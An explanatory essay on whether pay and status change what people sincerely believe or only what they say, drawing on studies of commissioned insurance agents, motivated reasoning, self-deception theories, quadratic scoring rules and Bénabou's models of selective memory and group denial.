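# How money and status change what people believe, and whether intelligence protects them

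## How to tell a changed belief from a convenient statement

People often hold opinions that bring them pay, rank or influence. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have asked how much these rewards change what people believe, and how much they only change what people say or who gets the job. Anyone who takes advice from people with a stake in the matter needs to know, because lies and sincere mistakes call for different precautions.

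A sales agent on commission is a simple example. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) sent trained auditors to life insurance agents in India to pose as customers and ask what to buy. Two common products were term insurance, which covers a death within a fixed number of years, and whole life insurance, which adds a savings element and costs far more for the same cover. A customer who combined term insurance with a savings account could get more than six times the value of a whole life policy, but agents could earn more by selling whole life. At one Indian bank that sold MetLife policies, commission could reach 35% of the first year's premium on whole life plans and 25% on term plans, and the whole life premium was much larger. In sixty pilot visits where term insurance would have suited the customer, agents gave the right advice 9%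 of the time.

Suppose that one of these agents tells a client that whole life insurance is the better buy. There are four explanations for the praise.

Some of what the auditors saw suggests that the agent may be lying. Agents responded to a customer's mistaken preference as strongly as to the customer's actual needs, which would be odd if they were giving a settled opinion. In July 2010 the Indian regulator began to require agents to disclose their commissions on a type of policy linked to the stock market. Agents then recommended that type much less and turned to whole life policies, which paid higher commissions that did not have to be disclosed. Still, the auditors recorded recommendations, not beliefs, and an agent could think well of both products but recommend the one that was easier to sell.

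Selection could produce the same sales pitch without any dishonesty. Selection means that people who already hold a view enter, or keep, the jobs that reward it: those who admire whole life insurance apply to sell it, and those who doubt it sell little and leave. The linguist and media critic Noam Chomsky gave a well-known version of this argument about journalists. Chomsky (1997), in *What Makes Mainstream Media Mainstream*, accepted that prominent columnists are right when they insist that nobody tells them what to write. His point was that they would never have reached their positions if they had pursued the wrong stories as junior reporters. (He also thought that elite schools and universities teach people to internalise the right opinions, so his account is not one of selection alone.)

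The agent may also have learned something from the job. Anagol and his co-authors grant that a whole life policy could suit someone who has trouble committing to saving. An agent who has watched many clients fail to put money aside has evidence for this that an economist comparing prices lacks. That evidence may well be lopsided, because people who save successfully on their own have little reason to call an insurance agent. But an agent who draws a reasonable conclusion from it is still learning from experience, and would draw the same conclusion from the same experience on a flat salary.

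The remaining explanation is that the commission changed the agent's mind. If so, the agent sincerely believes that whole life insurance is the better buy, but would not believe it on the same evidence if the other policy paid the higher commission.

All four explanations predict that people will hold or express opinions that favor their own pay, prestige or power, so a match between an adviser's opinions and interests doesn't show which explanations are correct. Several can also apply at once, as when a firm hires enthusiasts, shows them only its satisfied customers and then pays them for each sale.

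The best-known remark on this subject comes from the writer Upton Sinclair, who used to tell audiences during his campaign for governor of California that it is hard to make a man understand a thing if he draws his salary for not understanding it. In *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2017) traced the remark to the San Francisco Chronicle of 11 December 1934, which was printing Sinclair's account of the campaign. The quotation site WIST (2020) places it in chapter 20 of the book that followed, *I, Candidate for Governor: And How I Got Licked* (1935), and notes that people often credit it to H. L. Mencken.

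Taken literally, Sinclair's remark describes the last of the four explanations, or more exactly a belief that a salary prevents from changing, because his man does not understand. A similar passage that O'Toole found in a 1922 book by the British philosopher C. E. M. Joad is less clear on this point. One of Joad's characters complains that a parson will not *admit* an agnostic's arguments because his salary depends on not letting the agnostic refute him. That would be equally true of a parson who had privately lost his faith. An onlooker normally sees only that the man keeps disagreeing, which he would do under any of the four explanations.

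### Belief, assertion and implicit belief

To tell a changed belief from a convenient statement, we need to define belief by more than what people say. A belief guides action, expectation and private judgement. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, beliefs are unified by their role in producing action, and a person who believes a claim is typically disposed to act as if it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) adds other dispositions that philosophers often cite, such as being surprised if the claim turns out to be false and relying on it when carrying out plans. An assertion is made to an audience, and the speaker may have reasons for making it that are unrelated to its truth. People can also hold beliefs that they don't state. The Stanford entry mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps the opinion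 private.

Beliefs also come in degrees. Many researchers represent a person's confidence in a claim as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), and a reward might change that number without moving it across 0.5. An agent whose confidence in whole life insurance rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has changed a belief, even if their recommendation stays the same.

Some cases fall between belief and mere assertion, because a person can sincerely endorse a claim and yet not live by it. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) describes people who reaffirm a proposition every time they think about it, while their decisions, automatic reactions and unguarded remarks on related topics suggest the opposite. Social psychologists use the term "implicit belief" for an attitude that shows in conduct or indirect measures and conflicts with what the person consciously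 endorses. (Philosophers also use the term for things a person has never considered but would accept at once.) For example, an insurance agent might sincerely call whole life insurance the better buy, then choose term insurance for their own family without much thought. The agent is not lying to clients in the usual sense, but it would be misleading to say that the agent simply believes the sales pitch. Schwitzgebel reserves the word "belief" for the overall pattern of dispositions and calls the momentary endorsement a judgement. On that usage, a reward could change an adviser's judgements and leave their beliefs largely unchanged.

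### Motivated reasoning, rationalisation and self-deception

Writers often confuse the terms for how a reward could influence a belief. Motivated reasoning is reasoning whose conclusion depends partly on what the reasoner wants to be true. It produces motivated beliefs, which people hold partly because holding them is pleasant or useful. Rationalisation is finding reasons for a conclusion or an act that actually had another cause. An insurance agent who recommends a policy for the commission and then lists its merits is rationalising, whether or not the list convinces the agent. Self-deception is narrower than motivated reasoning, because it requires a person to reach a welcome belief by handling contrary evidence in a biased way.

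In *Mindful Economics*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2016) treat motivated beliefs as the result of a trade-off, usually unconscious, between accuracy and desirability. They list three features that separate these beliefs from mechanical mistakes. Motivated beliefs lean in whatever direction is useful, they are not confined to naive or inattentive people, and challenging them provokes emotion. The first feature is the most helpful for research on rewards. A person with a fixed tendency to overconfidence will overrate their talent everywhere, whereas a motivated athlete may attribute past wins to luck if that makes it easier to train for the next competition. Likewise, if a commission is shaping an agent's opinion, moving the commission to another product should move the opinion too.

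Philosophers disagree about whether people deceive themselves on purpose. The traditional account models self-deception on deceiving another person, which involves knowing the truth and intending the other person to believe something false. A self-deceiver would therefore have to believe a claim and its opposite at once, and carry out a plan that would fail as soon as they noticed it. Defenders of the intentional account reply that the mind is divided, or that the process is spread over time. Donald Davidson held that a person can keep two contradictory beliefs apart and never combine them into a single contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an official who destroys the records of a crime and plants false ones, expecting to forget having done so, and who a year later sincerely trusts the forged diary. Such cases are possible, but few people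 with a convenient opinion have done anything so elaborate.

Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, rejects the model itself. On the philosopher Alfred Mele's account nobody has to intend anything of the kind, or to know the truth beforehand. He offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats relevant data in a motivationally biased way.
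3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the normal manner and not through some freak chain of events.
4. The data that the person has at the time support the opposite belief better.

The second condition matters most, and Mele describes four ways of meeting it. A desire can make people explain away evidence against what they want, read contrary evidence as favourable, turn their attention elsewhere, or search harder for support than for objections. In one of his examples, a journal rejects Don's paper, and he concludes that the referees misunderstood a crucial point. A few weeks later he rereads the paper and the comments more impartially and sees that the referees were right. Don never set out to persuade himself that the paper was good while believing it was bad. An insurance agent could go through the same steps with a client's complaint.

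Mele supports this account with a study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who gave 161 students an article claiming that caffeine puts women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy drinkers were if anything slightly more convinced, so familiarity with coffee does not explain the women's doubts. When Kunda described a milder danger, the difference among the women disappeared. The heavy drinkers may have read the article more critically or less carefully, neither of which would require an intention to deceive themselves.

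Critics of Mele ask why people are not biased towards everything they want. José Luis Bermúdez calls this the selectivity problem, and thinks intention best explains why people deceive themselves in some cases and not in others. Mele answers that how people test a hypothesis depends on how much harm a mistake would do them. If overrating a product would do an agent little harm, while underrating it would spoil every working day, the agent will demand much more evidence that the product is bad than that it is good. Critics also object that self-deceivers often seem uneasy, as if they half knew the truth. To account for this, Mele later added the condition that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance of being wrong. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, takes a middle position, arguing that people deceive themselves through intentional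 actions but without intending to deceive themselves. For example, an agent may deliberately avoid an article about insurance costs because it is depressing to read.

Mele's account seems the better guide to paid opinion because it explains the ordinary cases with processes that Kunda and others have observed. If no hidden intention exists, neither a confession nor an honest search of one's memory will reveal one, so researchers have to change the reward and observe how beliefs respond. Mele's first condition is a matter of wording. Biased reasoning can reach a true conclusion by luck, so showing that a reward shaped a belief does not show that the belief is false.

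### Five tests of sincerity

Researchers use five main methods to separate the explanations. None of them is enough by itself.

| Test | What it excludes | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy incentive: a payment that is larger the closer a stated belief is to the truth | Lying, if the payment is worth more than the lie | Selection, ordinary learning, changed belief |
| Choices with one's own money | Lying, if the choice is private and costly | Selection, ordinary learning, changed belief |
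| Varying when people learn of the reward | Lying and ordinary learning, as causes of a difference between early and late learners | Changed belief, and also selection unless chance decides who learns early |
| Random assignment to the rewarded position | Selection | Lying, learning from what the position supplies, changed belief |
| Persistence after the reward ends | Lying for the sake of the reward | Selection, ordinary learning, changed belief |

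If beliefs guide action, then what people do with their own money is the best evidence of what they believe. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, imagines a businesswoman who ignores the signs that her company is failing and takes out a loan because she believes things are picking up. She is deceived, but the loan is evidence that she really holds the belief. Researchers use the same reasoning when they study financial advisers' own portfolios. This evidence is imperfect, because an adviser may buy a product to impress clients, or avoid it because the adviser's needs differ from a client's.

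A cleverer test, used in some laboratory experiments with paid advisers, is to vary when the advisers learn about their commission. They all see the same product and are told about the same commission, but some are told before they examine the product and others afterwards. A liar needs to know about the commission only when making the recommendation, so lying alone would lead both groups to make the same recommendations. If the advisers who were told early favour the commissioned product more, the commission probably affected how they looked at the evidence. Even then, both groups may also be lying to some extent, and the advisers who were told early may not be fully convinced.

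Random assignment guards against selection, in which people take a side because they already agree with it. Laboratory experiments, often using random assignment, have for decades found self-persuasion, a shift in private belief towards a position that one has been asked to argue. This is harder to isolate among working lawyers and politicians, because their private views may have led them to the side they argue. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) uses international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion. If the two sides' beliefs differ just before the debate, their earlier opinions cannot be the reason, apart from chance differences between the teams. Ordinary learning is harder to rule out. Debaters are not allowed to research the motion, but they have fifteen minutes to prepare, and they spend more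 of that time on arguments for their own side. Part of any shift may come from taking those arguments at face value and forgetting how one-sided the search was.

Continuing to express a belief after the reward for it ends is stronger evidence of sincerity than dropping it is of insincerity. An agent who still praises whole life insurance after retiring, with no commission left to earn, was probably sincere, although old friends and an old reputation can also keep a person loyal to a position. An agent who changes his or her mind on retiring may have been lying, or may have held a sincere belief that disappeared with the commissions, much as Don judged his paper fairly once the sting of rejection had faded.

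### The quadratic scoring rule

An accuracy incentive only works if honesty is the best policy for the person answering. Asking people how confident they are and paying them a bonus for being right would encourage them to report certainty whenever they leaned one way. Economists therefore use scoring rules, formulas that convert a stated probability and the eventual truth into a reward. Schwardmann and his co-authors used a quadratic one. In connection with a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, they asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. A debater who reports the probability r then wins a fixed prize with the chance

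w = 1 − (R − r)²

where R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose a debater thinks the statement is 50% likely to be true, but their side would benefit if it were. An honest report of 0.5 gives a 75% chance of the prize either way, since 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. A report of 0.7 gives a 1 − 0.3² = 91% chance if the statement is true and a 1 − 0.7² = 51% chance if it is false. The debater considers these equally likely, so the overall chance is the average, 71%, which is four percentage points lower than with the honest report.

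The same holds for any belief. If p is what the debater really believes, the overall chance of winning is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals p. The report changes the chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the amount of money, because cautious people would otherwise move their answers towards the middle to even out their earnings. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, showed that honest reporting is then best whatever a person's attitude to risk, provided they want the greatest chance of winning.

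Because the penalty is the square of the exaggeration, small exaggerations barely reduce the chance of winning. If a debater believes the probability is 50%, reporting 100% cuts the chance of winning from 75% to 50%, while reporting 60% cuts it by only one percentage point. The prize at the in-person debating competitions was 30 euros, so reporting 70% instead of 50% had an expected cost of 1.20 euros, and only if a random draw picked that answer for payment. A debater who liked to appear loyal to the team might easily accept that loss. To find out whether self-persuasion becomes less common when it costs more money, the researchers varied the prize at their online competitions between 5 and 50 euros, which raises the expected cost of the same exaggeration from 20 cents to 2 euros. If the two sides still differ when the prize is larger, lying becomes a less plausible explanation. If the difference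 shrinks, the result is ambiguous. The larger prize may have made debaters report more honestly, or it may have led them to reconsider something they sincerely believed. The second explanation would fit Bénabou and Tirole's claim that motivated beliefs respond to how much people lose by holding them.

In practice, the rule can also distort people's answers. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told participants the exact probability that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, and then asked them to report it. Participants who saw the numbers behind the payment gave false answers more often than those who did not, and their errors tended towards 50%. The likely reason is that moving towards the middle seems to risk a small loss for a larger gain. Reporting 70% instead of a true 80% lowers the chance of winning the prize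 by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. In an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, summarised in CRC TRR 190's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the rule produced larger errors than simply asking people without paying them for accuracy.

A pull towards the middle is more likely to hide a difference between two groups than to create one. When Danz and his colleagues repeated an earlier study of competitiveness, men were more overconfident than women among participants who had not seen the payment details, but not among those who had. The debaters in Schwardmann's study received the formula and a worked example, so their reports may understate how far apart the two sides were.

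## How a wish becomes a belief

Researchers can use a scoring rule to find out what an adviser believes, but not how the adviser came to believe it. People can't decide to believe that whole life insurance is good value because a commission depends on it, just as they can't decide to believe that it is raining. Epley and Gilovich (2016), in *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, argue that people reason their way to what they want to believe rather than simply believing it, and that the wish influences the reasoning.

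*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard account. People who want to believe something try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they believe it only if they succeed. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may work out a theory of why their personality suits academic work. They don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they might have argued for the opposite if they had wanted to believe it. Psychologists call this an illusion of objectivity. Because they need such a case, people often have to accept an unwelcome conclusion when the arguments for it are strong.

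### From the question to the verdict

A wish can influence a belief before any evidence appears, by affecting which question a person asks. An insurance agent who asks "Have any of my clients been glad of this policy?" will soon think of some. If the agent instead asks whether most clients would have more money with term insurance and a savings account, the answer is harder to work out and may be unwelcome. Kunda notes that people express different attitudes, and even describe themselves differently, when circumstances bring different knowledge to mind. Most of the evidence for this concerned outside cues, but Kunda proposed that goals can have the same effect.

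People also choose which evidence to look for. *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs* (Bénabou, 2015) describes a study by Emily Oster and colleagues of 700 people who each had a parent with the gene for Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disorder that greatly shortens life. Each had a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and a genetic test could show whether they had. Fewer than 5% ever took it, even among those whose symptoms made the disease almost certain. This alone is weak evidence of bias, because a person might reasonably refuse a test that could bring only dread. But the participants also failed to learn from the symptoms they already had. As clinicians' estimates of their risk rose to 99%, their own estimates stayed near 40%. They probably believed their own estimates, because their decisions about pregnancy, retirement and money looked like those of people who knew they did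 not carry the gene.

Once people have evidence, they have to decide whether it is enough. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, they tend to ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. Almost every claim has some support and almost every study has some flaw, so the answer to the first question is usually yes and the answer to the second is usually no.

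Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested the contrast with a logic puzzle that only about a fifth of people normally solve. They gave 44 students a questionnaire that showed whether each was high or low in emotionality. The students then read a hypothesis that everyone of one type in a certain sample had died early. Each of four cards stood for one person in the sample, with the person's type on one side and "early death" or "late death" on the other. The visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", and the students had to pick the two cards that would test the hypothesis. The right ones are the card with the type in question and the "late death" card, since only those two could reveal an exception, but most people overlook the "late death" card.

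Among students whose own type was supposed to die early, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the others. Each student read a randomly assigned hypothesis, and the same hypothesis threatened some students and not others, so neither its wording nor the students' personalities can easily explain the gap. The sample was small, but a second experiment with an insulting stereotype gave a similar result. Paying people for the right answer does little to improve their performance on this puzzle. The students who wanted to reject the hypothesis reasoned better than the rest, so a person can end up with biased opinions by thinking carefully only about unwelcome claims.

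Memory then changes the evidence people have. *Beliefs and Misbeliefs* (Bénabou, 2021) reports a study by Müller of 4,000 people in a farming region of Kenya. At the age of 22 they wanted 3.3 children on average. Ten years later they recalled having wanted 3.7, a figure that reflected roughly 40% their original plan and 60% what had happened since. Some may have forgotten the plan and guessed from the size of their family, rather than misremembered it out of a wish to feel in control of their lives. But laboratory work by the economist Florian Zimmermann makes a purely accidental explanation less likely. He found that good test results still affected people's opinion of themselves a month later, while the effect of bad results had largely gone.

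Finally, people decide when to stop. The online essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* points out that experimenters often hand people their evidence, whereas a house buyer has to go and look at houses, and at some point has seen enough. Imagine an agent who reads up to five reviews of a policy, each equally likely to be good or bad, and stops as soon as the good ones are ahead. The good reviews will be ahead at the end 69% of the time, instead of the 50% that the agent would get by always reading five. The agent can judge every review fairly and still get this result. (The good reviews only ever win by one, while the bad ones win by more than two on average, so an agent who remembers the margin need not be misled. One who remembers only which side won will be.)

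How far a wish can move a conclusion depends on how much the evidence leaves open. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, gives a formula for this. In his model a person settles on the conclusion that best combines plausibility with appeal. If the evidence leaves a bell curve of possible values with variance σ², the person's conclusion differs from the most plausible value by

distortion = v′ × σ²

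where v′ is the extra satisfaction from a slightly more welcome conclusion. Doubling the standard deviation therefore makes the distortion four times as large. An agent can easily take a convenient view of whether clients would have saved on their own, which is hard to know, but not of the premium printed on the policy. Little also shows that protecting one belief can distort others. A reader who likes a politician may respond to a newspaper's report of corruption by deciding that the newspaper is biased, despite having no wish to think badly of the newspaper.

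Kunda's account probably describes some people better than others, since some may not need the illusion of objectivity. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2021), in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, describe an experiment about a newlywed whose evidence suggested a high chance of divorce. Participants recognised this, yet judged him more justified in believing the chance was zero than in believing it was 70%. Jettinghoff (2025), in the doctoral dissertation *Believe What You Will*, found that people who approved of letting feelings and social ties influence factual beliefs showed a self-serving bias, while those who disapproved did not. When the motive was moral, however, even people who said they valued impartiality lowered their standards of evidence.

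### Reasons invented afterwards

In paid work, people often act first and reason afterwards. Their rationalisations may be mere talk, but sometimes they come to believe them. Cushman (2020) describes this process in *Rationalization is rational*: a person acts, works out which beliefs and desires would have made the act sensible, and then adopts them.

Gamblers think a horse more likely to win once they have bet on it. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into believing they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. People who thought they had chosen Greece began to like it more. The trick matters because people who choose Greece in an ordinary choice may already have slightly preferred it.

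Cushman argues that the invented reason is a "useful fiction". Habits, instincts and social norms guide much of what people do, and they contain information that deliberate reasoning lacks. An infant who pulls back from a ledge by instinct has no belief about heights, but if it invented one to explain the movement, it would correctly conclude that heights are dangerous. Natural selection shaped the instinct in response to that danger, and rationalisation makes the information available to deliberate reasoning.

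This defence works less well for an act that someone has paid for. People can learn about ledges from their instinct to avoid them, but a commission schedule mostly reflects what the insurer wants to sell. An agent who judges a policy by how often he recommends it will learn something true only if the insurer pays higher commissions on better policies. Cushman accepts that rationalisation can fail in particular cases and claims only that it is useful on average.

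The journal published replies with Cushman's article. Thomas and Sarnecka object that rationalisation sometimes leads to better decisions by making beliefs *less* accurate, so its usefulness isn't evidence that it extracts truths. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford questions how well researchers have established the phenomenon. Cushman's account of why rationalisation evolved remains a conjecture, but the holiday experiment is evidence that invented reasons change beliefs, whether or not he is right.

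### A model of selective memory

Bénabou and Tirole combine these processes in a model with three periods. In the first, a person receives good or bad news, perhaps about how well a product serves clients. In the second, the person acts on what they now believe and feels the emotions that belief brings. In the third, the truth comes out and the person faces the consequences.

People in the model want optimistic beliefs because hope and self-esteem are pleasant, and because confidence helps them to persevere and, as the biologist Robert Trivers argued, to convince others. They maintain these beliefs through selective recall. Bénabou and Tirole use the term loosely, since forgetting bad news, ignoring it and explaining it away all have the same effect in the model.

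Let q be the prior chance of good news and m the chance that the person remembers bad news. Someone with no bad news in mind could have got there in two ways. Either the news was good, which has probability q, or it was bad and the person forgot it, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − m). A person who allows for the forgetting will therefore believe that the news was good with probability

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − m))

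If q and m are both one half, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. A naive person, who doesn't consider that they may have forgotten, is certain the news was good.

Among four agents who match these odds, two get good news, one gets bad news and remembers it, and one gets bad news and forgets it. If they allow for forgetting, the three who remember no bad news each put the chance that their news was good at two thirds, and the fourth puts it at zero. The average is (3 × 2/3 + 0) / 4 = 1/2, which equals the share who received good news. If they are naive, those three are certain their news was good, and the average is three quarters.

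| | Allows for forgetting | Naive |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with good news | 2/3 each | 1 each |
| One agent who forgot bad news | 2/3 | 1 |
| One agent who remembers bad news | 0 | 0 |
| Average belief | 1/2 | 3/4 |

In a survey, three out of every four careful agents would say their product is probably good, though only half of the products are. The agents are still not overconfident on average, because those three each put the chance at two thirds, and two of them are right. Bénabou makes the same point about the many people who rate themselves above average. To show a general bias, researchers need to compare people's average confidence with the truth, not just count the optimists. But an accurate average doesn't show that everyone is facing the facts, because one of the three has had bad news and forgotten it. To identify that agent, researchers have to know who received which news.

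The model also helps interpret experiments in which people respond less to bad news than to good. The careful agents respond too weakly to both. After good news their belief is two thirds when it should be one, and after bad news it averages one third when it should be zero. Naive agents respond fully to good news, but after bad news their belief averages one half, the same as before the news. So where good and bad news were equally likely, a weaker response to bad news suggests that people don't fully allow for their own forgetting.

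### When denial pays

Denial benefits the believer when the belief is worth more than the believer's share of the damage from being wrong. To illustrate with a simplified version of Bénabou's condition, suppose an insurance agent will earn 30,000 rupees more in the coming years if whole life policies turn out to suit clients, and that looking forward to money is worth a tenth as much as having it. If the agent has just had bad news, still believing there is a two-thirds chance that the policies suit clients is worth 0.1 × 2/3 × 30,000 = 2,000 rupees. If acting on the mistake does 20,000 rupees of damage and clients bear 18,000 of it, the agent bears the other 2,000, which equals the value of the belief.

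At that point the agent does equally well by remembering or forgetting, so a recall chance of one half is stable. The agent would always forget if their share of the damage were below 1,500 rupees, and always remember if it were above 3,000. An agent who had to refund clients' losses in full would therefore take the bad news seriously. Nobody in the model needs to do this calculation consciously.

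Bénabou draws several predictions from the condition. Political opinions should be easy to distort, because one voter's mistake almost never changes an election result and so does that voter very little harm. Denial should be more common when the truth will come out only in the distant future, because people can enjoy the hope for longer. It should also increase with how much a person has committed and cannot withdraw. An agent who has sold one type of policy for ten years has more to lose from bad news about it than a new recruit, and may respond by committing still more.

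Forgetting bad news can leave a person worse off if they allow for their own forgetting. The four careful agents' beliefs average one half, the same as if nobody forgot anything. If pleasure rises in proportion to belief, the extra hope after bad news only offsets the extra doubt after good news, so the agents gain no pleasure on average and are worse off because of their mistakes.

### Denial in groups

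In this account, denial spreads through a group when it harms the other members and dies down when it helps them, because what colleagues do changes how hard the truth is to accept. Suppose a team hears that its project is going badly. If more effort would still do some good, members who ignore the news and keep working make everyone better off. That makes the bad news easier to accept, so each member has less reason to deny it. If carrying on makes the losses worse, as when a firm borrows more and more to rescue a failing product, members in denial make the truth more frightening for everyone else, who then have more reason to deny it too. Bénabou calls this second case "mutually assured delusion".

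In the harmful case, the same group can settle into either realism or denial. Bénabou shows that this is possible, for some strengths of feeling about the future, when

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − a)(−L)

where H is the return on carrying on after good news, L is the negative return after bad news, and a is the share of each member's result that depends on their own actions. Suppose that H is 1, L is −4 and a is one half. If good news has a 90% chance, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 2, so both outcomes are possible. If good news has only a 50% chance, the left side rises to 2.5 and they are not. Groups are therefore most at risk when disasters are rare but severe, and when members share a common fate and cannot easily leave.

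Denial spreads this way only when the losses fall on colleagues. When insurance agents sell poor policies, clients bear most of the loss. Each agent may still have a private reason for denial, but one agent's denial does little to make the truth worse for another. In a firm that might go bankrupt, everyone's job depends on what the others, especially the managers, refuse to see. Managers' mistakes hurt subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes hurt managers, so Bénabou expects delusions to spread from managers to subordinates more than the other way.

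Bénabou's examples include the energy company Enron and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which investigators blamed on NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking". These cases were picked after a disaster, and shared optimism has other sources. He acknowledges that firms may simply hire people who already agree. An experiment by Oprea and Yuksel gives better evidence that optimism can spread. Participants took an intelligence test and then estimated the chance that they had scored in the top half. When they could see the estimate of a partner from the same half, the pessimists raised their estimates towards those of the optimists, but the optimists did not systematically lower theirs. The upward shift was greatest in the bottom half, where it made people less accurate. It disappeared when people were grouped by chance instead of by test score. The experiment does not test Bénabou's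 explanation that shared losses make denial contagious, because a partner's optimism could not change anyone's score.

### Bias or prior belief?

Much of the evidence for motivated reasoning comes from studies in which people judge similar material differently depending on its conclusion. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found that people rated arguments about gun control and affirmative action as stronger when they agreed with them. Critics reply that this may be rational, because people who have good evidence for a view should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as anyone would doubt a study that put the average adult's height at four feet. Kunda reports that psychologists raised a similar objection in the 1970s, arguing that self-serving conclusions might only reflect what people already expected.

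A short calculation shows how strong the objection is. Suppose that four in five studies report the truth and the rest are no more accurate than a coin toss. Two readers see a study that contradicts a claim. The first had thought the claim 90% likely to be true, and the second 10%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, the first reader should now think the study is 44% likely to be one of the reliable ones, and the second should think 88%. The first reader will therefore look biased to the second, even though neither wants the claim to be true or false.

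Jettinghoff looked for a double standard that prior beliefs would not justify. He argues that a strong prior belief can justify doubting a good study, but can't make a single anecdote count as evidence about a national policy. In one of his experiments, 336 Americans read four items about banning concealed handguns: a large economic study, a citizen's experience, an opinion poll and a pastor's opinion. They were randomly assigned to read items that all favoured the ban or items that all opposed it. For each item, participants said whether a completely logical truth seeker would use it as evidence of whether such bans work. They said yes 49% of the time when the items suited their own views on guns, and 18% when they did not. The gap appeared for the anecdote, the poll and the pastor's opinion as well as for the study.

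Across three of the experiments, people who counted an anecdote as evidence rated its quality at about 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, not far below the 2.4 that people gave to studies they accepted as evidence. The pattern held in an experiment about taxes on the wealthy. In a repeat of that experiment, the difference for the anecdote was too small to distinguish from chance, although there was still a difference for the poll and the pastor's opinion.

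This answers only part of the objection. Someone with good reason to think handgun bans work also has some reason to think a story of a ban working is typical, and may therefore call it evidence. Jettinghoff concedes that some of the scepticism towards unwelcome studies may be rational. This scepticism was more common than the promotion of weak evidence, and harder to remove. When participants first sorted kinds of source into evidence and non-evidence, without knowing which side each source supported, they no longer favoured convenient anecdotes and opinions, but they still rejected inconvenient studies more often than convenient ones.

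Bénabou describes an experiment by the economist Michael Thaler that leaves less room for prior beliefs to affect the results. Participants guessed a number, such as the change in crime after a gun law, choosing a value they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true number was above their guess, or that it was below. The message was equally likely to come from a computer that always sent true messages or from one that always sent false ones. Since participants considered "above" and "below" equally likely, the message gave them no information about the number or about which computer had sent it, however strong their earlier opinions. On neutral questions, most of them understood this. On nine out of ten political topics, they thought the message more likely to be true when it favoured their party, and this bias was greatest among strong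 partisans. Men, but not women, showed the same bias about their own performance.

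## Why status might reward sincere belief

An insurance agent who wants a commission needs the client to believe the sales pitch, but has no obvious need to believe it too. A lie would earn the same commission, and the agent would still know which policy to buy for their own family. Similarly, if colleagues admire people who praise the company's products, insincere praise should be enough to gain status. Selective memory and uneven scrutiny explain how people come to believe what benefits them, but not why human minds work this way.

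### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed an answer in 1976, in a foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals often deceive each other, evolution will favour those that can spot deceit. That in turn will favour some self-deception, because an animal can't give away what it doesn't consciously know. The psychologist William von Hippel joined him in developing the idea. The argument of von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, runs roughly as follows:

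1. People can gain by misleading others, for example about their abilities or intentions.
2. The others lose by it, so they look for signs of conscious lying, such as nervousness.
3. Lying is also hard work, because a liar has to keep both the truth and the story in mind, and people punish a lie more severely than an honest mistake.
4. Someone who believes the falsehood shows no signs of lying, does no extra work and can truthfully plead a mistake.
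5. Where these advantages outweigh the harm from acting on a false belief, evolution will favour minds that deceive themselves.

They add that people who overrate themselves show more confidence than they have earned, which brings its own social advantages. This part of the theory applies most directly to status. In an earlier paper, *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, Trivers suggested that self-deception may have several sources, not just its usefulness in fooling others.

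Much depends on the second step. In *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011), the psychologist Aldert Vrij objected that the theory was presented without evidence that people are good at detecting lies, and that existing research contradicts this claim. He also pointed out that people who believe their own stories are not lying, but the theory can accept that point because it only concerns the meaning of the word. The research on detection is a bigger problem. In a 2006 review of the experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

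Von Hippel and Trivers think such experiments underestimate people's ability to detect lies, because the liars are usually strangers with little at stake and the listeners often can't question them. Their reply to commentators, *Reflections on self-deception*, considers ten questions, including lie detection, and concludes that none requires a major change to the theory.

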